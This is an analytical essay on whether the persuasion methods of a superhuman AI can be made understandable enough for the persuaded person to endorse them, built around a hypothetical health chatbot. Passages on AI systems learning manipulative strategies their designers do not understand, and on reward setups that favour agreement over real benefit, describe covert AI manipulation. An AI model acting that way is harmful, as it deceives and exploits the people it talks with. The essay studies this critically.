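# Whether a superhuman persuader's methods can be made comprehensible to the persuaded

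## The demand for full knowledge and what it would include

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. Most of it is harmless and much of it is useful, but some of it is manipulation, which is influence that wrongs its target by how it works, regardless of what it gets the target to do. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Under one proposal, the full-knowledge test, an influence is legitimate only if the persuaded person would endorse it knowing all of its methods and aims.

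That knowledge seems attainable when the persuader is human. A car salesman's techniques have names, and an honest salesman could explain them to a customer. The test is much harder to apply to AI systems. Their behaviour comes from trained networks that their own makers cannot interpret, and such a system may become a superhuman persuader, one that changes minds more effectively than the best humans, perhaps by strategies that humans cannot follow. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems already do so in text conversation. Whether humans can follow how they do it is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what "all of its methods" covers.

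In an imagined case, Ana is fifty-eight and has high blood pressure. She has twice refused the drug her doctor recommends, mostly because she remembers her mother being dizzy and unsteady on the stairs while taking similar tablets. Her health service's chatbot, which is built on a large language model, starts a conversation with her about the refusal. It asks about her mother and tells Ana that her caution makes sense. It tells her how many in a hundred people like her stay free of a stroke on the drug, explains that changing the dose can often deal with dizziness, and suggests a four-week trial that she can stop when she likes. It adds that the decision is hers. After twenty minutes, Ana says yes. In this case, every statement in the conversation was true and the drug will probably do her good.

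That supposition removes falsehood and harm from the case, so if anything is wrong with what happened to Ana, it must be how the chatbot influenced her. In the full-knowledge test, endorsement means her considered approval of that influence, not of the drug. She may be glad to be on the drug and still resent how she came to take it, or she may regret the drug and have no complaint about the conversation.

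Philosophers have several accounts of what would make an influence on Ana manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of them into three families, which describe manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as tricking the target into a faulty belief, feeling or motive, or as applying pressure that falls short of coercion. One of its examples of pressure, from Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 history of informed consent, is close to Ana's situation. A doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor hides nothing and says nothing false. A chatbot can write as if it might withdraw its goodwill in the same way, although it has none to withdraw.

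The chatbot's opacity also needs explaining, because it is easy to mistake for secrecy. A large language model is a network of billions of numbers that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by gradually adjusting them until the network predicts its training text well. Later rounds of training push it towards replies that score highly with human judges or another program. The developers know this procedure in detail and can print out every number, but they cannot tell from the numbers why the chatbot asked about Ana's mother. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, infer that a model may use manipulative strategies its designers do not understand. A health service could therefore give Ana everything it has and still not answer her question.

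### Where the demand comes from

In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, the Kantian philosopher Korsgaard asks what is wrong with lying to people for their own good. She picks benevolent lies for much the same reason that Ana's chatbot tells only truths. Without bad motives, any wrong that remains must belong to the lie itself. Korsgaard argues that a person has a right to decide whether her own actions will contribute to a given end. To decide this for herself, she needs power over her actions, which force takes away, and knowledge of what is going on, which lies take away.

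Korsgaard's illustration is a borrower who asks for fifty dollars and promises to repay it next week, knowing that he can't. The lender thinks she is contributing to a short loan. In fact she is contributing to the borrower's keeping her money indefinitely, an end on which she never got a vote. Korsgaard insists that this wrongs the lender even if she would have given him the money had she known. Somebody who steals your voter registration card and votes in your name does not put things right by explaining that he chose your candidate. (Not everyone in this tradition ranks the two conditions equally. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, argues that where the harm is the same, deceiving a person is the graver wrong.)

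Ana kept her power over her actions, since she could have closed the chat and can still leave the tablets in a drawer. But it is unclear whether she knew what was going on. In Korsgaard's loan example, the missing knowledge concerns the end, so her argument most directly supports a demand that Ana know what the chatbot is *for*. A demand that she know how its sentences worked on her requires a further step in the argument.

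Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Their shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), specifies that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They require awareness, which they explicitly distinguish from rationality, and they say a manipulated person can decide quite rationally. Once someone knows that another party is trying to influence her, and how, she can weigh that fact along with everything else, and the decision stays hers.

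One of Susser and colleagues' examples closely resembles Ana's case. You plan to spend an evening drinking martinis, though you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them. You read the articles and stay sober. The articles are accurate and the outcome is better by your own lights, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because your friends influenced your deliberation without your noticing. It would not have been manipulation if they had openly set out to tempt you. Critics object that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are visible. Still, the account is attractive in Ana's case because it explains how a true and helpful conversation could wrong her.

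The phrase "full knowledge" appears in a discussion of nudges. A nudge is an arrangement of someone's options that uses a psychological quirk to steer the choice while leaving every option open, like a school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, observes that nudges tend to work better when people are unaware of them, and that people who notice the quirk at work usually try to correct themselves. For example, buyers of a new car will readily add an expensive radio on the day of purchase, though they would never pay that price for the same radio a day later. They become uncomfortable with this once someone points it out. Bovens takes their discomfort as a sign that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with, since nothing about the day of purchase justifies the difference.

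He adds that it is not clear which way people will correct. Some will refuse the radio on the day, and others will reason that if it was worth the money yesterday, it is worth the money today. Knowing about the quirk only makes them want to be consistent. So if Ana learned that the chatbot had framed its stroke figures in the encouraging direction, she might drop the drug, or she might look at the figures framed both ways and keep taking it. As Bovens describes it, full knowledge is valuable whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

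These three accounts support three different demands. Korsgaard's loan example depends on the lender not knowing the end, the martini case on the target not knowing that anyone is influencing them, and the car radio case on the buyer not knowing about a mechanism in their own head. The phrase "full knowledge of methods and aims" combines all three demands, which makes the test sound better founded than any one of the arguments makes it.

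### The argument

Applied to superhuman persuaders, the full-knowledge test yields a short argument with a drastic conclusion:

1. An influence respects a person's autonomy, her capacity to govern herself, only if she would endorse it with full knowledge of its methods and aims.
2. Nobody can endorse what they cannot understand.
3. The persuaded cannot fully understand a superhuman persuader's methods.
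4. So persuasion by a superhuman persuader cannot respect the autonomy of the persuaded.

The conclusion holds even when the persuader is benevolent and its claims are true. If the chatbot is a superhuman persuader in its domain, the argument implies that the conversation with Ana is objectionable however well it turns out. Susser and colleagues allow that a manipulative influence may sometimes be justified all things considered, so the chatbot need not be switched off. But they hold that such influence still carries a real harm that someone has to weigh, and the argument implies that no improvement in the chatbot's honesty or kindness could remove that harm.

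The most natural objection to premise 1 is that it requires too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objection Susser and colleagues discuss, asks what must be disclosed before an influence stops being hidden. When a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychological mechanisms that make them effective? Susser and colleagues think not, because people have never been transparent to themselves and get by on reliable assumptions. The average smoker can tell that the authorities want people to stop smoking, and understands roughly how the picture informs and disgusts. If this rough understanding is enough for smokers, the word "full" in premise 1 needs a defence that the hidden-influence account does not supply.

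Korsgaard's argument challenges the same premise from the opposite side. The premise concerns what Ana *would* endorse, but for Korsgaard a hypothetical answer cannot replace an actual chance to decide, just as the thief's correct guess cannot replace your vote. This doesn't refute Premise 1, which states only a necessary condition. But a chatbot that passed the full-knowledge test might still have wronged Ana if nobody gave her the chance to apply it.

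It is also unclear whose endorsement counts. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI alignment, points out that human goals are themselves under-determined and open to manipulation, which makes it very hard to find a principled difference between counsel and manipulation. If the conversation changed how much Ana cares about living long compared with living without tablets, then when she approves of it afterwards, she is judging by standards that the chatbot helped to set.

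Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. It seems a truism because endorsing something requires some idea of what it is, but people soberly endorse plenty of things they understand only in part, such as general anaesthesia. Premise 3 contains the word "fully" and premise 2 does not, so the argument is valid only if premise 2 is read as "nobody can endorse what they cannot *fully* understand", which is not a truism.

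A defender of the argument also needs to explain what "cannot" means in the third premise. Ana might be unable to understand the chatbot's methods because nobody has told her, because the explanation would take her ten years to read, or because no human mind could hold it. Only some of these obstacles look permanent. Superhuman success also doesn't imply that the methods are strange to humans. A persuader might beat every human by doing familiar things without ever getting tired or losing its temper.

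There is also a gap between premise 3, which is about Ana as she is, and premise 1, which is about an Ana with full knowledge. If the idea of a fully informed Ana makes sense, she would have no trouble understanding anything. The conclusion follows only if the endorsement must come from someone with Ana's actual powers of understanding. Someone who thinks an idealised, better-informed Ana could give it on her behalf can accept premises 2 and 3 and still reject the conclusion.

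### Five things Ana might be told

Most of these disputes depend on what full knowledge would include. The same difficulty arises in defining covert influence by AI. A person may not know a system's decision procedure, how its developers trained it, or that any system is operating, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which of these kinds of ignorance, if any, is essential to the definition. In Ana's case, it helps to separate the aim of the influence from four levels of its method: the deployer's instructions, the strategy, the selection and the mechanism.

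The aim is what the influence is meant to achieve, and for whom. Suppose the health service wants fewer strokes among its patients and fewer expensive hospital stays. Ana could be told this in one sentence and probably wouldn't mind. Other aims would trouble her more. Susser and colleagues imagine smokers discovering that the alcohol lobby had paid officials for those cigarette warnings in order to drive people from smoking to drinking. The public rightly feels manipulated, even though the pictures haven't changed. Likewise, if Ana learned that the drug's manufacturer had paid for the chatbot, she would very likely judge the same conversation differently. A material detail is a fact that would change the persuaded person's verdict if she learned it.

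Full knowledge would also include the deployer's instructions, the text that the health service gives the model before any patient types anything. In Ana's case, the health service might tell the model to raise the refusal, find out the reason for it, keep to an approved list of facts about the drug, try again after a first no but not after a second, and pass anyone with chest pain to a nurse. These instructions are probably the easiest part of the method to disclose. Ana could read them in a minute and would learn a fair amount, but she would not learn why the chatbot spent four minutes on her mother, since no instruction mentions mothers.

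The strategy is the pattern of moves, described in ordinary words. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a taxonomy of 42 persuasion techniques, classing 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Several entries fit Ana's conversation. The stroke figures are evidence-based persuasion, and the remark that her caution makes sense is complimenting, which the taxonomy defines as saying positive things about people to increase liking and influence. Another entry, priming, covers small cues that work subtly and often unconsciously.

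So Ana may learn very little from the name of a strategy about whether she could have noticed it, and the name may also hide what she'd want to know. "Evidence" is a fair name for the stroke figures, but the chatbot gave the number who stay well and left her to work out the number who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90 per cent survival rate than of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient, and a label like "evidence-based persuasion" doesn't settle the question.

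An account of selection would explain why the chatbot made a particular claim to her at a particular moment. It would explain why the chatbot asked about the mother before giving the stroke figures, and why it offered the trial at the fifteenth minute rather than the second. Perhaps her record mentions a family history, or her replies were getting shorter, which in the training data tended to happen before people gave up. A list of strategies leaves out these reasons, which are often what people object to. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" and let advertisers reach them at that moment. The company denied that its data was used this way. The alarm was about the timing, regardless of what was being advertised. For Susser and colleagues, an influence can be manipulative without being targeted, but the more closely it fits one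 person's vulnerabilities, the more reason there is to worry.

A full explanation of why a persuader chose a claim might be disappointing, because there may have been no particular reason. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with human persuaders. When human targets brought their own values to the conversation, o3 succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 45 per cent. Both succeeded far more often than they would have against a perfectly rational target that received the same information. The human targets seemed to tolerate, and perhaps respond to, large amounts of information even when it wasn't tailored to what they didn't know. The experiment used policy-style proposals, not medicines, so it doesn't show how a health chatbot works. But if Ana's chatbot worked that way, the true answer to "why this claim, to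 me?" would be that it made a great many claims and some of them persuaded her.

The remaining item is the mechanism, which has two halves. The first is the specific computation in the network that made a question about Ana's mother more probable than a paragraph about salt. The second is what happened in Ana. Talking about the stairs may have reduced her fear of the tablets, or it may have made her trust whoever was listening. The four-week limit may have changed her estimate of the risk, or it may only have made it easier to say yes than no. Ana cannot tell which by introspection, and her doctor could not have known either if the doctor had done the persuading. If full knowledge includes this second half, hardly any persuasion between humans has ever met the demand. A defender of the argument must either exclude it or explain why its absence matters more when the persuader is a machine.

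### A general notice or a recognisable instance

Ana may learn any of these things in two ways. The health service might announce on its website that its chatbot uses persuasive techniques to encourage treatment. Or she might be able to spot a technique during the conversation, as the chatbot uses it on her. Bovens drew this distinction for nudges, calling the first type interference transparency and the second token interference transparency, a token being a single instance of a type.

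He arrives at the distinction through subliminal images. If these worked, a government fighting obesity could splice pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, each too brief for anyone to see. Most people would object, even if the government announced the plan in advance. The announcement would make the type of intervention completely transparent, but viewers still could not tell when it was happening or what the pictures showed. Accepting the policy would let the government show whatever it liked, and before the next election it might replace the carrot-eaters with pictures of the incumbent. In the cafeteria, by contrast, anyone who looks can see where the fruit is.

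Bovens settles for transparency *in principle*, meaning that a watchful person must be able to recognise each instance of a nudge and work out the intention behind it. He does not require a notice beside every nudge, since these techniques work best when people are unaware of them, and a billboard by the food line explaining the arrangement would weaken its effect. He also thinks it isn't enough that experts with special equipment could expose what the government is doing, because people want to be able to do this themselves if they decide to be watchful.

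The behavioural scientist Pelle Hansen sets out a similar standard in notes for a 2017 panel on the ethics of nudging. Hansen counts a nudge as transparent if the people it affects can reconstruct, from the intervention itself, who arranged it, with what intention and by what means. Hansen treats whether they can do this as an empirical question, with an answer that varies with people's competence. By that standard, the same conversation could be transparent to a retired pharmacist but not to Ana.

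A watchful Ana could catch some of the chatbot's moves as they happened. She could notice the compliment, and with some practice she could turn the stroke figure round and ask how many people have a stroke anyway. So part of the strategy passes Bovens's test. The selection mostly fails it, because Ana sees only her own conversation, whereas everyone in the cafeteria line sees the same shelf. If the chatbot leads with side effects for one patient and with grandchildren for another, nothing in either transcript shows it. She would have to compare her transcript with other people's, and even the operator may struggle to help. Carroll and colleagues report a legal scholar's warning that organisations which personalise their marketing produce so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

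The network half of the mechanism most resembles the subliminal images, because Ana cannot perceive it however watchful she is. Specialists may be able to study parts of it with purpose-built tools, but Bovens wanted something that ordinary people could do for themselves, without special equipment. Anyone who thinks expert inspection is good enough for Ana has to reject that part of his view.

### What counts as the aim of a trained system

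Of the five things, the aim is usually the easy one to learn when the persuader is human, because it is what the person is trying to do, and one can at least ask. Susser and colleagues' account depends on there being such a person, since it counts an influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. With Ana's chatbot it is not obvious who that would be, because the staff of the health service never saw the conversation and did not choose the chatbot's moves.

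Developers train such a system by having it produce replies, scoring them with a number called the reward, and adjusting the network so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Suppose the health service wants to prevent strokes, but the developers of Ana's chatbot gave reward whenever a patient agreed to treatment by the end of the chat. The chatbot would then be rewarded even when patients agreed just to end an awkward conversation and never collected the tablets. Training may also leave the system disposed to do something that matches neither the reward nor the health service's goal. Someone who told Ana "the aim is to prevent strokes" would therefore be sincere but quite possibly wrong about the system she was talking to.

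Carroll and colleagues distinguish *incentive* from *intent*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. It may still never learn the behaviour, for instance because training was too short or the system was too weak to discover it. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, that is, if it behaves "as if it is reasoning and pursuing an incentive". They say this definition implies nothing about a theory of mind in the machine or about its moral status. It is meant to separate a systematic pattern, such as a manipulative sentence that turns up whenever it would help, from a possible accident, such as one that turns up once in a thousand conversations.

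This "as if" notion can be tested, at least roughly. One approach they describe identifies agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this to Ana's chatbot, testers might set up practice patients who agree at once but make it plain that they will never go to the pharmacy. If the chatbot thanks them and signs off, it behaves as if its aim were to get their agreement. If it asks what is stopping them, it behaves as if its aim were to get them treated, or at least something beyond agreement. This comparison has the great advantage that no one has to look inside the network, but it can distinguish only between aims the testers thought of. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may represent the world in concepts that do not match human ones, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anybody's mind even when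 it has that result. In that case, finding out the aim, which is the easiest of the five things to state, would require a good deal of knowledge about the mechanism, which is the hardest.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, which a persuader receives during a conversation as estimates of the other party's beliefs shift. In one scenario, a lab manager must persuade a senior scientist to preregister and replicate a result before submitting it to a journal. The scientist has a hidden profile that resists pressure, however good the arguments. The first two turns achieve nothing. In the third, the persuader proposes a definite thirty-day plan with no forms and no committees, and this turn accounts for 71.6 per cent of its reward for the episode. One measure of belief shifts only in the fourth turn, when the persuader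 hands the decision back and invites the scientist to set the terms. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, brought the same character's measured beliefs to their peak by the sixth turn but got no decision in the remaining four. Changing someone's beliefs and getting their agreement are therefore separate targets, and a system rewarded for one need not behave as if it were pursuing the other.

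This closely resembles Ana's evening, when she was offered a short trial with an end date and then told that the decision was hers. A doctor who said this would be acknowledging her right to refuse, but a system trained on a reward like this one may say it because it works on people who dislike being pushed. Both may well be true of the system, and Ana cannot tell from the sentence itself. She would learn more from seeing what the chatbot does next when a patient relies on that assurance and says no.

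## In what senses a method could exceed human understanding

The claim that Ana cannot understand her chatbot's methods could mean at least four things. The methods might depend on ideas that no human mind can form. They might combine familiar ideas in a rule too long for anyone to hold in mind. Each piece might be easy to understand, but there might be too many pieces, or they might come too fast, for anyone to check. Or the methods might exploit facts about Ana that she cannot observe in herself. More time would help Ana with a long rule or with too many claims, but not with an idea she can't form. Being cleverer wouldn't tell her much about how talking about her mother affected her.

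### Ideas that no human could form

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that human minds cannot solve some problems, such as how the brain gives rise to consciousness. On this view, called cognitive closure, more research wouldn't help, because the limit lies in the kind of mind humans have. Other animals make the idea plausible, since a dog can live beside a thermostat all its life without getting any closer to the idea of regulating temperature, and it would be odd if humans were the only species without such limits. If humans do have such limits, an AI system might have ideas about persuasion that humans cannot form.

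Deutsch (2011) takes the opposite view in *The beginning of infinity*, arguing that explanations have infinite reach, subject only to the laws of physics, and that humans can make them. People differ in speed and memory, but on this view, as DYEL's *Universal explainers* summarizes it, any human mind with enough time and the right knowledge could understand whatever any other human mind can. *David Deutsch’s worldview*, a set of reader's notes, gives one supporting argument: if something could not be explained, that fact would itself have an explanation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone could understand why a thing can't be explained and still not understand the thing itself.

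According to a review on the site Fourmilab, Deutsch holds that humans can explain everything, either by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the necessary tools, which include computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". Even if he is right, his claim is about what the species can explain given unlimited time. If those descendants do the explaining, humanity may have explained the chatbot, but Ana won't have understood it, and she was the one who was supposed to give the endorsement.

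Persuasion is unlikely to involve wholly alien ideas, because part of the process happens inside a human being. If a question about her mother persuades Ana, it presumably does so through her memories, her fear of the tablets or her trust in whoever is asking, and she has words for all of these.

Some words might work on a person by a route that has little to do with their meaning, and something similar has been found in language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary, trained only that word until it reliably produced a particular behaviour, and then asked the model what the word meant. Some of the synonyms it gave produced the behaviour too, even though people would see them as unrelated to it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025)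 recounts a case in which the word was trained to produce one-sentence answers and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" made its replies much shorter.

Suppose people had a few switches like this, and a persuader found one by trial and error. Perhaps nobody would know why the word worked. But someone could tell Ana that it worked in one sentence, using words she already knows, and she could object to it immediately. She would lack a scientific explanation, which is common and doesn't show that there is anything her mind can't grasp.

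In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that machines have concepts for which humans lack words, and they propose coining those words. This would be pointless if people could not learn the concepts, so their position implies a gap in vocabulary, which is much milder than closure.

### Yampolskiy's argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI must be partly incomprehensible to humans, meaning that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate. He offers several arguments, which vary considerably in quality.

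One argument starts with a lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is accurate but nearly useless, while one that names only the top two is readable but omits ninety-eight others that also counted. Yampolskiy generalises this with a fact about data compression. There are fewer short strings of symbols than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions may therefore have no exact explanation shorter than the complete record. The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's decisions are among the things that can't be shortened. Something that can't be shortened may also be easy to understand, as a random telephone number is.

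Another argument relies on Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning. A bigger problem is that Ana wants to know what produced the question about her mother, not a proof that it was the best possible move. Gödel's theorem doesn't change the fact that a finished computation has a finite record of every step that led to its output, though that record may be unreadable.

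Yampolskiy also appeals to differences in intelligence. Adults tell small children that the stork brings babies, and the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult may be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. He says any concept that needed an IQ above 250 would be out of everyone's reach, since nobody has ever tested so high. But an IQ score ranks people against other people, so it is unclear what "needing an IQ of 250" would mean. Children also grow up and learn where babies come from. Yampolskiy allows that people could in theory follow a superintelligence's explanations given infinite time, which is close to Deutsch's position. Most of what remains of his argument concerns the length of explanations and the time needed to follow them, so it gives little support to the idea that there are concepts humans can never have.

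### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn what a superhuman system knows, and the best evidence comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contains many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans don't have.

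AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took lines of play that it preferred and compared them with worse lines it had considered from the same position. At each step of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. They searched for a second list, v, whose product with z was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the worse one:

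v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

Of the lists that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to have zeros for most of its entries. Each list v chosen this way was a candidate concept, and positions in which it favoured AlphaZero's choice served as examples of that concept.

Many candidates were worthless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program on the concept's positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if features of AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than features of human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per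 cent of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

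In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised people. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" once he had seen the point. If this is typical, superhuman chess knowledge consists largely of human ideas in unfamiliar arrangements.

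The result may not be typical, because the filters selected for concepts that a learner could pick up, although the learner in that test was another AI. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and admit that the puzzles may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they learned.

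The grandmasters also learned without being told anything in words. The method doesn't produce verbal descriptions of the concepts, and the researchers admit that their own attempts to describe them are incomplete. A knack is enough for playing better chess, but it probably isn't enough for endorsement. If Ana had only a knack for guessing the chatbot's next move, it's hard to see what she would be approving.

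Later work suggests that a strategy can be easy to state even when it is very hard to find. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people play a game of moving through a network of gains and losses, in which the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. In groups made up only of humans, one person in 600 discovered this. In fifteen other groups, the first of five generations included three machine players that had found the strategy in training, and later players could copy anyone from the generation before. Nine of those groups were still using the strategy in the last generation, and in each generation some 30 to 50 per cent of the human players described it in writing. The researchers had designed the game so that people could learn the strategy, and they contrast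 it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has so far given biologists no comparable new intuitions.

Systems that explain their own play are also improving. The chess model in Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, plays about as well as a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in English. Other language models graded its explanations for fluency and coherence, but a fluent explanation may teach a human reader nothing.

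Schut and colleagues chose chess because it is a favourable setting: centuries of play show fairly well what humans already know, and good moves are easy to verify. A grandmaster who doubts the bishop move can play the position out, but Ana can't test the question about her mother that way. If the question works, she observes her own agreement, which doesn't tell her whether the question was a fair way of getting it. A good chess move also stays good after the opponent has understood it, whereas Bovens's car buyers began to correct themselves as soon as they noticed the quirk.

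AlphaZero also differs from a persuader as a teacher, because nothing in its training rewarded it for what a grandmaster believes. A persuader's training may reward it for what people believe, so its lesson about its own methods could itself be persuasion. Coaching debaters on an AI persuader is a closer test than chess because the subject is at least persuasion. The chess results make it less likely that superhuman methods in general are beyond human understanding, but they are much weaker evidence that a patient could learn and judge the methods a system is using on her.

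### Rules too long to hold in mind

A method might use only familiar ideas and still be too long for anyone to take in. The standard measure of length here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits (0s and 1s) of the shortest computer program that produces something. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to explanations of AI. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program ("repeat 01 half a million times"), but a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. No general procedure can find the shortest program for everything, so in practice one can show that a description is short enough but not that it is the shortest.

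Imagine a persuader that has six turns and chooses one of 16 arguments at each. Its choice depends on how the other person has replied so far, and replies come in 8 kinds. Before the first turn there is one possible history, before the second there are 8, before the third 64, and so on:

1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,449

The persuader's complete rule specifies which argument to use after each of these histories. Picking one of 16 arguments takes 4 bits, so the rule takes about 150,000 bits if no pattern shortens it. With 64 arguments and 32 kinds of reply, the rule would be over a thousand times as long.

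| | 16 arguments, 8 kinds of reply | 64 arguments, 32 kinds of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 37,449 | 34,636,833 |
| Bits per choice | 4 | 6 |
| Complete rule, if patternless | about 150,000 bits | about 208 million bits |
| Time to read it at one entry a second | about 10 hours | about 400 days |
| The six choices actually made | 24 bits | 36 bits |

The last row is tiny because it takes few words to state what the persuader said. Explaining why it said that may take many more, because the reason for the fifth choice lies in a rule that also covers thousands of conversations that never took place.

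But Ana may not need the whole rule. Suppose she wants to know only what the smaller persuader would have said next if she had changed any one of her replies. Five of her replies were followed by another argument, and each could have been one of seven other kinds. That makes 35 extra entries, or 140 bits. For the larger persuader it is 155 entries, or 930 bits. Rao proves more generally that an explanation that has to be accurate only near one case can be far shorter than one that has to be accurate everywhere. From the 35 entries, Ana could see, for instance, that the chatbot would have brought up her mother whatever she had said.

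The large figures also depend on the rule having no pattern. Most *possible* rules have none, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one rule in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But a trained persuader isn't a random draw from the possible rules, and a rough calculation shows that it couldn't be patternless over a long conversation. A network of 100 billion numbers at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. With 64 arguments and 32 kinds of reply, a patternless rule for ten turns would need about 218 trillion bits, over a hundred times more than the network contains. The network's behavior over ten turns must therefore have a great deal of pattern. Its rule could still be too long for anyone to read, since writing it down could take up to 1.6 trillion bits.

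A full chess strategy names a move for every position, so it grows exponentially, like the invented persuader's rule, with about 35 possible replies at each of the opponent's turns. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, took strategies for short puzzles from a chess engine, kept only the opponent's best few replies, and had language models describe the result in words. As they kept more replies, the file listing the strategy grew exponentially. The verbal descriptions grew much more slowly and guided language-model players about as well as the file did. So these strategies had patterns that ordinary English could capture in good part.

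Human readers gained less. Thirty students averaged 0.437 on puzzles without help, on a scale that estimates the chance of winning from the final position. They averaged 0.513 with descriptions written by an AI model and 0.531 with descriptions from a chess manual. Perfect play would have scored 0.722, so the descriptions closed between a quarter and a third of the gap. Shortening lost some of the content, and the students presumably lost more in following the text.

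*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that humans can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to everything the AI does. The paper uses shortness as a proxy for interpretability, because people can read and remember only so much. Roughly, the system's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least as great as the complexity of the environment. If a system predicts well in a complex environment, any completely faithful explanation of it must therefore be long.

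That result nearly rules out Ana having *full* knowledge of the rule. But complete faithfulness is a severe standard, since it requires an explanation from which one could calculate the system's probable output for any input. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving it up and explaining the parts that matter for the purpose at hand. Ana's doctor would fail the same standard, because nobody, including the doctor, could write down what the doctor would say after each of 37,449 possible histories. Yet patients don't usually conclude that their doctors are incomprehensible. Length alone therefore can't make a machine's persuasion worse than a person's. It would have to be combined with something else, such as the lack of any shared sense of what doctors are generally trying to do.

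### Too many pieces to check

A chatbot could also make plain statements faster than Ana can check them, even though she understands each one. This depends on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. If the chatbot makes forty in twenty minutes and Ana needs three minutes to look up each one, checking them all would take two hours, and she would have agreed by then.

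This obstacle is the easiest of the four to reduce. Because each claim can be checked separately, Ana can save the transcript and answer tomorrow, or split the list with her sister and a pharmacist. She can also check a sample, but if four of the forty claims are false and she checks ten at random, she has a 30 per cent chance of finding none of the false ones. Even checking all forty would not show her what the chatbot left out.

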